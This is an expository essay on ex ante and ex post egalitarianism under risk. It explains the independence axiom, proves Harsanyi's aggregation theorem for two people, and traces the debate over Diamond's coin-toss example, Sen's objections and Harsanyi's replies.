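# Ex Ante and Ex Post Egalitarianism and the Independence Axiom: Diamond's and Myerson's Examples

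## Equal chances and equal results: the terms and the axioms

Ex ante and ex post egalitarianism are two views about what equality requires when outcomes are still uncertain. Economists and philosophers usually introduce them with a simple case. A government has one indivisible good, such as the last dose of a drug, and two people have equal claims to it. Officials could give it to the first person or toss a fair coin. Either way, one person gets the drug and the other doesn't, so someone who judges only by final results has no reason to toss the coin. Many people would still toss it, because it gives both a fair chance. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, the economists Epstein and Segal (1992) start from this case, which they take from an example Peter Diamond published in 1967, and they favor the coin toss.

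An ex ante egalitarian (the Latin means "from before") wants people's prospects to be equal before the coin lands. An ex post egalitarian ("from after") wants what people actually have to be equal once it has landed. Neither view is unusual, but each conflicts with a principle that most economists accept without much thought.

### Lotteries and utility numbers

A *lottery*, or prospect, is a list of possible social outcomes with their probabilities. It need have nothing to do with gambling: a vaccination programme with known odds of success is a lottery, and so is a certain outcome, which has probability 1. An outcome (a, b) gives the first person utility a and the second utility b. For now, having the good counts as 1 and going without as 0. Three lotteries matter most:

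- S gives (1, 0) for certain.
- T is a fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- J is a fair coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0).

S and T are the government's two options. J arises in a different case, where two doses travel in one van that has an even chance of arriving in time, so either both people do well or both do badly.

A lottery can be a prize in another lottery. For lotteries p and q and a number α between 0 and 1, the *mixture* αp + (1 − α)q gives each outcome α times its probability under p plus (1 − α) times its probability under q. We can picture this as a first draw that selects p or q and a second that plays out the selected lottery. T is the half-and-half mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Mixing T half and half with S gives the first person a 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 chance of the good. Mixing T half and half with J gives all four outcomes probability 1/4, as if each person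 had tossed a separate coin. The theory treats a two-stage lottery and the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities as equally good. This too is an assumption, and the philosopher Stefánsson remarks in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that people often forget it.

The utility numbers come from choices among lotteries. Stefánsson gives the example of a woman who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. Suppose an apple has utility 1 and a citrus fruit has utility 0. If she finds a banana for certain exactly as good as a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of a citrus fruit, the banana's utility is 0.75. She would then choose the banana over a coin toss between an apple and a citrus fruit, which has an expected utility of 0.5, but she would gamble if the chance of an apple were 80%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for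 anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, have no circular preferences, respond smoothly to changes in probability and obey the independence axiom. Such a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 10, 25 and 30 would describe the woman's fruit preferences as well as 0, 0.75 and 1.

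That freedom matters as soon as there are two people, since the theorem gives each person a separate scale and nothing to connect them. Adding 5 to all of the second person's numbers leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but it turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 5) and (0, 6). Anyone who gives priority to the worse-off person would now want the first person to have the good. The two sums are still equal (both are 6), but they would not be if one person's unit changed. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit Amartya Sen with the point that adding utilities requires only that *differences* be comparable between people, while Diamond's complaint about S and T has force only if *levels* are comparable. The debate about equality under risk therefore assumes comparable utilities. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, makes this assumption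 openly and lets the numbers represent any notion of advantage, subjective or objective, as long as a person's expected value correctly measures that person's interests beforehand.

### Independence, Pareto and anonymity

Under the *independence axiom*, lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when the mixture αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as the mixture αq + (1 − α)r, for any third lottery r and any α above 0. The woman with the fruit prefers a banana to the toss between apple and citrus. Suppose a preliminary coin toss now decides whether she gets to choose, and on tails she receives a date instead. By independence, she still picks the banana, because both plans give her the same chance of a date.

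Much of the later argument relies on one consequence of independence. Suppose p and q are equally good, and let r be q. Then αp + (1 − α)q is as good as αq + (1 − α)q, which is q. A mixture of two equally good things is therefore as good as either of them, so tossing a coin to choose between them is never an improvement.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down the independence axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, it was implicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's set-up, and Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published it, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Paul Samuelson began as a severe critic of expected utility theory, as Moscati (2016) recounts in *Retrospectives*. In 1950 the statistician Leonard Savage persuaded him by letter, at first with an argument about bets. Samuelson later found the axiom's usual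 defence more convincing, and published it in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952). It rests on an idea already present in von Neumann and Morgenstern, that the branches of a lottery are "mutually exclusive".

Shoes illustrate the idea. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, so the value of a bundle need not be the sum of the values of its parts. But a lottery that pays a left shoe on heads and a right shoe on tails never pays both, so the tails prize cannot improve the heads prize, and it would be odd to let it affect the choice of what to receive on heads. Epstein and Segal draw the same contrast with a bottle of red wine and a steak. Someone who likes the two equally may well care whether dinner is mostly wine or mostly steak, but has no reason to care whether the odds are two to one for the wine or for the steak.

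Many people violate the axiom. Stefánsson gives a version of the best-known example, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised. Offered either £2,400 for certain or 33 chances in 34 of £2,500, many people take the certain sum. But if their choice has only a 34% chance of taking effect, and they get nothing otherwise, many of the same people switch to the £2,500 option. The only change is that both options have been mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Savage initially chose this way too, but on reflection called it a mistake. Most economists agree, and treat expected utility theory as a good standard for how people should choose even though it describes their actual choices poorly.

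The shoe example does not settle whether it is also a good standard for a *society*. If T comes up tails, the first person goes without, but did have a chance. The defence from exclusive branches shows that the two prizes cannot be enjoyed together, but it does not obviously show that a chance that came to nothing is irrelevant to whether the loser was treated fairly. Diamond pressed this objection.

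Under *ex ante Pareto*, p is socially better than q if everyone's own prospect is at least as good under p and someone's is better. In its indifference form, society is indifferent between p and q if everyone is. "Ex ante" means that people judge their prospects before the uncertainty resolves. The principle is most attractive when they agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato give an example of what can go wrong when they don't. One person thinks the first of two states has probability 0.6, and the other thinks it has probability 0.4. A project would bring the first person 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, and the other person the reverse. Both expect a gain of 8, so both want the project, but each thinks the other is mistaken about the odds. Diamond's and Roger Myerson's examples avoid this complication by using probabilities that everyone shares.

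John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if everyone shares the same probabilities, ex ante Pareto and the expected utility axioms for each person and for society force society to rank lotteries by a weighted sum of utilities. Such a sum does not measure how equally utility is distributed.

*Anonymity* is the requirement that rearranging which person gets which utility level leaves an outcome equally good, so (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1). With infinitely many people, this can conflict with Pareto, as Goodman and Lederman (2024) explain in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*. Suppose people are numbered by the integers, and everyone from 0 upwards has utility 1 while everyone else has utility 0. Shifting every utility level one place up the line lowers person 0's utility to 0 and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the new outcome is worse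 by Pareto's standard but equally good by anonymity. The conflict doesn't arise with finitely many people, and Diamond's and Myerson's examples need only two.

### Two orders of evaluation

Let W be a function that turns a list of utilities into a single number for how good the outcome is, taking equality into account. A simple example is W(a, b) = min(a, b), which scores an outcome by the utility of its worst-off person. Under risk, we both apply W and take an expectation, and the order of these steps distinguishes ex ante from ex post egalitarianism.

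*Ex ante egalitarianism* ranks lotteries by W(E u), which applies W to people's expected utilities. *Ex post egalitarianism* ranks them by E W(u), which applies W to the utilities in each final outcome and then takes the expectation. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) quotes Myerson's conclusion: "The timing of social welfare analysis may make a difference."

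An egalitarian W is *concave*, meaning that for any two lists of utilities, W of the list halfway between them is at least the average of their two W's. The minimum, for example, gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 0 each and (1/2, 1/2) a score of 1/2. The sum of square roots, √a + √b, is also concave. Under it, an extra unit for the better-off person counts for less than one for the worse-off, and (2, 2) scores about 2.83 while (4, 0) scores 2. The plain sum is the borderline case and gives both lists a score of 4.

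For concave W the halfway rule extends to every lottery (Jensen's inequality), so W(E u) is never smaller than E W(u). The gap can be large. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to place a public facility to keep the longest distance anyone travels short. If two people live two units apart and a coin toss decides whose home the facility is built at, each expects to travel one unit, so the largest expected distance is 1, the same as if it were built midway. But one of them always has to travel two units, so the expected largest distance is 2, twice what it would be midway.

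T and J show the difference between the two criteria most clearly. Both give each person an even chance of the good, so the expected utilities are (1/2, 1/2), with a minimum of 1/2, and an ex ante egalitarian is indifferent between them. But their outcomes differ. Under T someone goes without whichever way the coin lands, so the minimum is always 0, and so is its expectation. Under J the minimum is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expectation is 1/2.

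| | Heads | Tails | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected minimum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| J | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column gives the utilitarian evaluation. T always produces one unit of utility and J produces two or none, so the average is the same. In J's favour, nobody under it ever has less than anybody else, but half the time this equality consists in both people having nothing, and neither of them prefers J to T for their own sake. Gajdos and Maurin, who take the comparison from work by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, think each order of evaluation misses something real, because taking expectations first erases the difference between T and J, and applying W first erases the difference between T and S.

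The ex post ranking of T and J depends on the choice of W. If W is the sum of square roots, T and J both have an ex post score of 1. This W adds up a separate contribution from each person, so its expectation depends only on each person's own chances, which are the same in both lotteries. To prefer J, an ex post egalitarian needs a W that depends on how one person's utility compares with the other's within the same outcome. The minimum is one such function. Another is (3 × lower + higher)/4, a two-person version of the Gini index, which gives T a score of 1/4 and J a score of 1/2.

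Any criterion of the form E W(u) satisfies independence, because its value for a mixture αp + (1 − α)r is α times the value of p plus (1 − α) times the value of r, so the term for r cancels from any comparison. But an ex post egalitarian who prefers J to T violates the indifference form of ex ante Pareto, since both people are indifferent between the two. The ex ante criterion W(E u) satisfies that form because it depends only on each person's expected utility. Goodman and Lederman say ex ante Pareto alone rules out both kinds of egalitarianism, with Diamond's example ruling out the ex ante kind and Myerson's the ex post kind. That cannot be quite right for the ex ante kind, which only independence threatens. The strict form of Pareto also requires W to rise whenever anyone's utility rises. The minimum fails this requirement, since it scores (0, 1) no higher than (0, 0), but the Gini version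 meets it.

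## Harsanyi's theorem, 1955: from the axioms to a weighted sum

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, but the early utilitarians gave almost no argument for adding. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to total an act's good and bad tendencies for each person it affects and then take the balance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, say that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick also took adding for granted. Economists of the Pareto school later rejected the sum because they doubted that anyone could measure one person's utility and compare it with another's. The economist Abram Bergson instead proposed a *social welfare function*, a formula of almost any shape that each person could choose to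 suit their own ethical views, including egalitarian ones.

Harsanyi's paper of 1955 aimed to show that the choice is much less free than this once outcomes are uncertain. The theorem in it, which economists now call the aggregation theorem, has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the expected utility axioms.
- Society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too. By "society" Harsanyi meant anyone who is judging from a social standpoint and not out of self-interest.
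- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This is the indifference form of ex ante Pareto.

The premises imply that, for any von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the people and V for society, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and b such that V = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b. The constant b adds the same amount to every outcome's value, so it never affects a comparison, and society ranks lotteries by the expected value of the weighted sum w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

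### The proof for two people

Suppose the outcomes (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are all possible. Let x and y be the expected utilities that a lottery gives the first and the second person. Society's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, so they have a scale V on which a lottery's value is the expected value of its outcomes. The zero of this scale is arbitrary, so let V(0, 0) be 0.

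The first step uses Pareto indifference. If two lotteries give the first person the same x and the second person the same y, both people are indifferent between them, so society must be as well. A lottery's social value therefore depends only on (x, y), and we can write it as F(x, y). T and J both have the pair (1/2, 1/2), so they have the same value. An ex post egalitarian who prefers J to T must reject this step, but an ex ante egalitarian can accept it, because F could still be the minimum of x and y.

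The second step uses independence, which makes F linear. A lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability x and (0, 0) otherwise has the pair (x, 0), and its value is x times V(1, 0). Writing w₁ for V(1, 0), we get F(x, 0) = w₁x. In the same way F(0, y) = w₂y, where w₂ is V(0, 1). Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives a lottery with the pair (x, 0), and tails gives one with the pair (0, y). The value of this toss is (w₁x + w₂y)/2.
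- Heads gives a lottery with the pair (x, y), and tails gives (0, 0). The value of this toss is F(x, y)/2.

Both tosses give the first person an expected utility of x/2 and the second person y/2. By the first step, the tosses have the same value, so F(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y. When x and y are both 1, the two tosses are T and J, so the theorem depends on a general form of the indifference between T and J.

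The proof uses independence wherever it equates the value of a mixture with the average value of its parts. An ex ante egalitarian denies that the two are always equal. If F is the minimum, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each worth 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 1/2. Diamond objected to this step in 1967, and Harsanyi replied that society should meet a higher standard of rationality than individuals do. Theorems published since 2017 drop independence and still rule out a concern with equality.

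In *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) prove a version of the theorem that, in its simplest case, uses the two orders of evaluation. Pareto implies that society's value for a lottery has the form W(E u), and independence implies that it also has the form E W(u). The two forms agree for every lottery only if W is linear. Someone who accepts both premises must therefore reject both ex ante and ex post egalitarianism.

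### The weights

Pareto indifference allows weights of any sign. With weights of −1 and −1, society is indifferent whenever every individual is, but it prefers whatever makes people worse off. The strict form of ex ante Pareto excludes such weights. It requires (1, 0) to be better than (0, 0), so w₁ is positive, and likewise w₂.

Anonymity makes the weights equal, because it requires (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose values are w₁ and w₂, to be equally good. S, T and J then all have the same value. Without anonymity, S and T can differ, but the value of T is halfway between w₁ and w₂, so tossing the coin is never better than giving the good to the person with the larger weight.

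Equal weights mean something only if the two people's scales are comparable. If every number on the second person's scale doubles, halving that person's weight keeps society's ranking the same, so a suitable choice of units can make any positive weights equal. Harsanyi admitted in 1955 that the weights need not be equal, and later made them equal by choosing units in this way. Mongin and Pivato object that no premise of the theorem justifies this choice. Anonymity does, but it is an additional premise that presupposes comparable utilities.

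In 1953 Harsanyi had derived equal weights from a different argument, that of the *impartial observer*. The observer ranks social outcomes without knowing which member of society they will be, and has an equal chance of being each one, with that person's tastes. If the observer obeys the expected utility axioms, they rank the outcomes by average utility.

The two-person proof also assumed that every combination of the two people's utilities is possible. Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, which he didn't state until 1992, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note. The theorem is still true without it, but the weights may not be unique. If two people always fare equally well, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 2 and 0.

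### Is it a sum of wellbeing?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. He wrote in 1977 that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). The classical utilitarians wanted to add up how well people's lives go, whereas Harsanyi's sum adds up numbers that come from people's choices among lotteries. The two scales may rank a person's outcomes in the same order but space them differently.

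An example from Mongin and Pivato shows how easy it is to confuse them. Someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain. On this person's von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, the step from $500 to $1,000 is larger than the step from nothing to $500. This comparison only restates their preference for the gamble. They may simply like taking risks, so it doesn't show that the second $500 would do them more good than the first.

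John Weymark developed Sen's objection. As *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) reconstructs it, the objection is that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal, meaning that it establishes only a ranking, while utilitarianism needs *cardinal* utility, on which the sizes of differences have meaning. The cubes of someone's expected utilities describe their lottery preferences just as well, since cubing never changes which of two numbers is larger. If everyone's expected utilities are cubed, Harsanyi's formula becomes a weighted sum of cube roots. Society's ranking stays the same, so the plain sum reflects how the theorist chose to write the numbers down.

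If utility is a concave function of wellbeing, a plain sum of utilities may give priority to the worse off, though this cannot be seen from the utility numbers alone. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, so that wellbeing levels of 16, 4 and 0 have utilities of 4, 2 and 0. If one outcome gives two people wellbeing of 16 and 0, and another gives them 4 each, total utility is 4 in both cases. A society with equal weights is therefore indifferent, even though the first outcome contains twice as much wellbeing. If the second outcome gave them 5 each, society would prefer it, even though its total wellbeing would be 10, compared with 16 in the first. Philosophers call this *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it.

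An egalitarian can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's axioms and still give priority to the worse off, but that priority must be exactly as strong as people's caution about their own prospects. In the example, each person finds wellbeing of 4 for certain as good as an even chance of 16 or 0. So everyone is indifferent between 4 each for certain and a coin toss that gives one of them 16 and the other nothing. By Pareto indifference, society is too. By anonymity the two results of the toss are equally good, and by independence the toss is as good as either. So 4 each is as good as 16 for one and nothing for the other. An egalitarian who thinks that inequality between people is worse than risk within a single life can't give the worse off more priority than this without rejecting an axiom.

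S, T and J still tie. If the good raises its owner's wellbeing from 0 to 16, all three have an expected total utility of 4. How much a gain counts depends on the recipient's level of wellbeing, and the gap between the recipient and anyone else doesn't matter in itself.

### Replies to Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi was not persuaded by the objection. He answered that if society should maximise a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, then refusing to call those utilities welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves grants that this misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi. In her view, words such as "wellbeing" and "happiness" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so there was no definite scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. She compares the question to asking whether one box is twice the size of another, which has no answer until someone says whether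 size means side length, face area or volume. Measuring wellbeing by choices among lotteries is one way to fix the scale, and on that scale the sum is utilitarian, at least in a weighted form.

The defence works only if nothing else already fixes the scale, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other ways to fix it. Health economists, for instance, use years of life. If living two years in some state is as good as living one year in good health, a year in that state counts half as much. But this assumes that wellbeing adds up over time. Another method counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice, so it assigns more wellbeing to people with finer senses. The most general method directly ranks exchanges of one outcome for another by how large an improvement each is. It places no substantive restriction on what makes a life go well, so it is the hardest alternative for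 Greaves to dismiss.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without relying on the meaning of words. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total wellbeing, on a scale defined without lotteries. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. By the aggregation theorem, the ranking must then also follow a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If outcomes are varied enough, the same ranking can follow both sums only if each person's wellbeing scale is itself a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale. In the square-root case, for example, a classical utilitarian ranks 16 and 0 above 4 each, but the axioms make the two equally good, so the classical utilitarian must give up an axiom.

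Their result narrows the dispute but doesn't establish equal weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin see two ways to escape it. One is to deny that utilitarians must apply Harsanyi's premises to lotteries, but they know of no utilitarian who would defend this. The other, which they take much more seriously, is to reject independence or ex ante Pareto on their merits. For egalitarians, whether to reject either axiom was always the important question, because S, T and J tie whether or not the sum counts as utilitarian.

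### A shared attitude to risk

Blackorby and colleagues point out that if anonymity applies to wellbeing, everyone must have the same attitude to risk in wellbeing. Suppose the first person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing and the second person's is a quarter of theirs. Wellbeing of 16 gives either person a utility of 4, so with equal weights it doesn't matter which of them has it and which has nothing. But it does matter who has wellbeing of 4, which gives the first person a utility of 2 and the second a utility of 1. No other weights make both swaps neutral. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it incredible that everyone should share one attitude to risk. They suggest that if everyone must, risk neutrality is the natural candidate, which would make utility proportional to wellbeing and the sum properly utilitarian. This argument is weak, since any shared degree of caution satisfies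 the axioms equally well.

Hosoya's *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) uses the method of ranking exchanges, which the mathematician Franz Alt worked out in 1936. In 1999 Charles Harvey proved a counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem for this method. If society counts two improvements as equal whenever they are equal for everyone, then society's scale of improvements is a weighted sum of people's scales. Hosoya shows that when both theorems apply to the same society, and any combination of individual utility levels is possible, each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern scale must match their scale of improvements.

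Suppose they didn't match, and the first person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their money while their improvements are proportional to the money itself. Let some fixed benefit raise the second person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility by 1. Raising the first person's money from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9 also adds 1 to their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, so society must find each of these raises exactly as good as the fixed benefit. But on the scale of improvements the three raises are worth 1, 3 and 5, and the fixed benefit can't equal all of them.

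Fleurbaey and Mongin regard a very similar result as support for Harsanyi. Hosoya finds it suspicious that two different ideas of utility must coincide, and blames Pareto indifference. If lotteries affect only one person, society has to rank them as that person does, so society can never be more cautious than its members. Hosoya thinks people who act for others should be more careful than they are with their own affairs.

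That is hard to accept when only one person is affected, because a more cautious society would refuse them a gamble that they want and that harms nobody else. Extra caution is easier to defend when everyone could lose together, as under J. A society that feared this would prefer T, which always saves somebody, while an ex post egalitarian prefers J. Pareto indifference rules out both preferences.

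## Diamond's example, 1967, and the dispute between Harsanyi and Sen

Harsanyi's proof requires society to value a mixture at the average value of its parts. Diamond (1967) objected to this requirement in a two-page comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Diamond compared two policies, S and T, for two people in two equally likely states of the world, heads and tails.

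| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| T | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks the two policies as equally good. Diamond wrote that T "seems strictly preferable to me", because it gives the second person a fair shake and S does not.

Mongin and Pivato point out that the economist Robert Strotz had already used Diamond's example, or something very close to it, in 1958 and 1961, and had called it a paradox for the notion of a just distribution of income. Diamond used it against Harsanyi, and it became famous after Sen discussed it in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Sen shared the objection, with the reservation that it requires comparable utility levels.

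Diamond aimed the example at the *sure-thing principle*, Savage's version of independence for prospects described state by state. It holds that if two prospects have the same result in some state, that result must not affect the choice between them. S and T both give (1, 0) on heads, so the choice should depend only on tails, where S gives (1, 0) and T gives (0, 1). Someone who cares about chances can't accept this, because for them the shared result determines which prospect is better. The first person gets the good on heads, which is a reason to give it to the second person on tails. If both prospects gave (0, 1) on heads instead, the same reasoning would favour the first person on tails.

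Diamond was willing to keep the principle for individuals. He wrote that a person choosing for themselves may reasonably care only about final states, while "society is also interested in the process of choice". One way to defend this difference is to ask who could complain. If the woman with the fruit gambles on an apple and gets a citrus fruit, she alone bears the bad result, and she also had the chance of a good one. When officials allocate a drug, the patient who goes without can ask why it went to somebody with no better claim. "You had the same chance" is at least some answer, but the officials can't give it under S.

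### The derivation

The conflict with independence takes three lines:

1. By anonymity, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good.
2. Mix each of them half and half with (1, 0). Mixing (1, 0) with itself gives (1, 0) for certain, which is S. Mixing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives T.
3. Both mixtures use the same third lottery in the same proportion, so by independence S and T are equally good.

The proportions make no difference. A coin that favours the first person 99 times in 100 is also as good as a fair one.

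The derivation doesn't use a Pareto principle, and no Pareto principle could rank S and T, since the first person prefers S and the second prefers T. Someone who still thinks T is better has to reject independence, reject anonymity, or deny that the pairs of numbers fully describe the outcomes.

Rejecting anonymity does not justify preferring the coin toss, even if one of the two people matters more. If (1, 0) is at least as good as (0, 1), mixing both equally with (1, 0) makes S at least as good as T. If the reverse holds, mixing both equally with (0, 1) makes giving the second person the good for certain at least as good as T. So independence alone excludes the view that a fair toss is better than giving the good to either person for certain.

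The outcomes may need a fuller description, because losing a fair toss may differ from being passed over by an official. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, takes a similar view, blaming Harsanyi's definition of the alternatives rather than his requirements for society's preferences. If the numbers do describe everything that matters, the only remaining option is to reject independence.

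An ex post egalitarian accepts the derivation. Any W that satisfies anonymity gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, so S and T have the same expected score, however strongly W favours equality. Diamond's example therefore separates ex ante egalitarians from everyone else, but the two kinds of egalitarian don't have opposite preferences in it. They do in an example that Mongin and Pivato discuss. One prospect gives (3, 1) for certain, and the other is a fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Both have an expected sum of 4. Expected utilities are (3, 1) under the sure prospect and (2, 2) under the toss, so an ex ante egalitarian prefers the toss. But the toss always leaves a gap of 4 between the two people, and the sure prospect leaves a gap of only 2, so an ex post egalitarian prefers the sure prospect. The Pareto principle again doesn't rank the two prospects, because each person prefers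 a different one.

Rejecting independence isn't enough to justify preferring T to S. Mongin and Pivato note that a much weaker principle, *statewise dominance*, implies indifference between them. Under this principle, a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. S and T have the same outcome on heads and equally good outcomes on tails, so each is at least as good as the other. Someone who violates independence in the way Allais described, by giving extra weight to certainty, can still accept dominance and would then be indifferent between S and T. Diamond's supporters therefore need to reject both principles.

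A toss that delays treatment, so that the winner gets 0.9 instead of 1, shows how large this break is. An ex ante egalitarian who ranks options by the minimum of expected utilities still prefers the slow toss, which scores 0.45, to S, which scores 0. Yet (0.9, 0) is worse than (1, 0), and (0, 0.9) is worse than (0, 1), which is as good as (1, 0). Whichever way the coin lands, society will end up with a worse distribution of utility than the one it turned down. Diamond's supporters have to say that the final distribution is not all that matters. Diamond claimed this from the start, but the slow toss is a harder case for them than the original because they must defend choosing an option that is certain to end in a worse distribution.

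### Other reasons for drawing lots

People draw lots for many reasons, most of which are consistent with Harsanyi's position. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat, without drawing lots, after a ship sank in 1841. Judge Baldwin, who presided, thought that lots should have decided who had to go. In his view, a draw puts people with equal rights on an equal footing, and no other method can "guard against partiality and oppression".

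Equal footing and protection against partiality are separate reasons for a draw. Sailors who pick the victims themselves may spare their friends, and a rule that requires a draw prevents this. A utilitarian can approve of such a rule because of its effects on behaviour over time. A utilitarian can also accept Karni's point that a fair military draft may improve the recruits' morale and the army's performance. Suppose a fair draw adds 0.05 to each person's utility. Then the toss leads to (1.05, 0.05) or (0.05, 1.05), with a total of 1.1 either way, so it ranks above S by Harsanyi's sum without violating any axiom.

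In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders discusses the public outcry after officials in Brighton and Hove, England, used a lottery to allocate school places. Saunders argues that when claims are equal, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. Epstein and Segal add that a lottery lets society avoid "playing God" when it decides who receives an organ or who goes to war. This second reason is harder to express as utilities because it concerns what officials do, not what anybody receives.

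Diamond's example excludes all of these reasons, because whoever gets the good has a utility of 1 and the other person has 0, whether or not officials tossed a coin. The only remaining reason to favour T is the equal chance itself. Saunders explains its value by treating an equal chance as a surrogate for an equal claim. The two patients can't both have the drug, so officials give them equal chances of getting it instead. This is the reason that conflicts with independence and that Harsanyi had to answer.

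### A higher standard of rationality

Harsanyi rejected Diamond's argument in 1975, in a paper whose title asks whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", by which he meant following the expected utility axioms. He thought Diamond had the difference between individuals and society backwards. He argued that people who break the axioms in their private affairs harm mostly themselves, while those who act for others, and above all for a whole society, owe a higher standard of rationality. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, went further and called the axioms "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

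Sen replied in 1976 and 1977 that one can agree that officials should meet a high standard of rationality but deny that independence is part of it. Diamond's example is a reason to doubt that rationality requires independence, so Harsanyi could not defend the axiom by appealing to rationality without assuming what was in dispute. Mongin and Pivato agree that this defense begs the question, and suggest instead using the example to test how rationally compelling the axioms are.

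Sen was right about this argument. The demand for a higher standard may even favour tossing a coin. Someone with a spare concert ticket may give it to whichever friend they like, but an official with one dose of a drug may not choose between patients that way. The extra standard we hold officials to is mainly impartiality, and a draw is a common way to show it.

Harsanyi could have used a stronger argument that does not beg the question, Samuelson's point that only one branch of a lottery can occur. The point is correct as a claim about benefits. If the coin lands on heads, the second person has a utility of 0 under T, just as under S, and having had a chance doesn't make that any better. Someone who prefers T must therefore hold that a fair chance can make a policy better even when it leaves nobody better off. Epstein and Segal hold this and explicitly disagree with Harsanyi's rejection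 of lotteries as a means to fairness. Neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, and the dispute is about whether fairness can make a policy better without benefiting anyone.

### Nature's lottery

Harsanyi also argued that even if a fair draw has value, a natural one has already taken place, because accidents of birth and later life determine who is talented, who falls ill and who stays healthy. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than this great biological one.

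The argument applies to S and T from a standpoint before birth, when neither person knows which of the two they will be. This is the standpoint of Harsanyi's impartial observer. Under S, each has an even chance of becoming the first person, who gets the good, and under T each also has an even chance of getting it. The expected utilities are therefore (1/2, 1/2) under both policies, so even an ex ante egalitarian should be indifferent. Mongin and Pivato think this reply goes deeper than the appeal to rationality, because it uses ex ante reasoning against Diamond.

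The reply depends on the idea that each of us had a chance of being somebody else, and it's not obvious what that means. According to Mongin and Pivato, the philosopher John Rawls was probably the first to raise a problem about personal identity against Harsanyi's observer. An observer who sets aside all their own preferences seems to no longer be anyone in particular, so it's unclear whose judgement they are reporting. Epstein and Segal don't rely on the standpoint before birth, and consider it only to show that their view still holds there.

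Even if the idea does make sense, the observer can still treat the two sources of chance differently. Under S, the observer's even chance of the good comes entirely from not knowing who they will be, while under T it comes entirely from the coin, because they will face the same toss whoever they turn out to be. Mongin and Pivato cite work from 2010 by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that lotteries over identities and lotteries over outcomes need not obey the same axioms. An observer who prefers lotteries over outcomes to lotteries over identities will choose T. Harsanyi's indifference follows only if the observer regards the two sources as equivalent, and a supporter of Diamond has no reason to grant that.

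Harsanyi's argument also requires more than nature's draw. A chance of being born as the first person was a chance of getting the drug only if officials were going to give it to the first person, whoever that turned out to be. If they choose after meeting both patients, no earlier draw determined who gets the drug.

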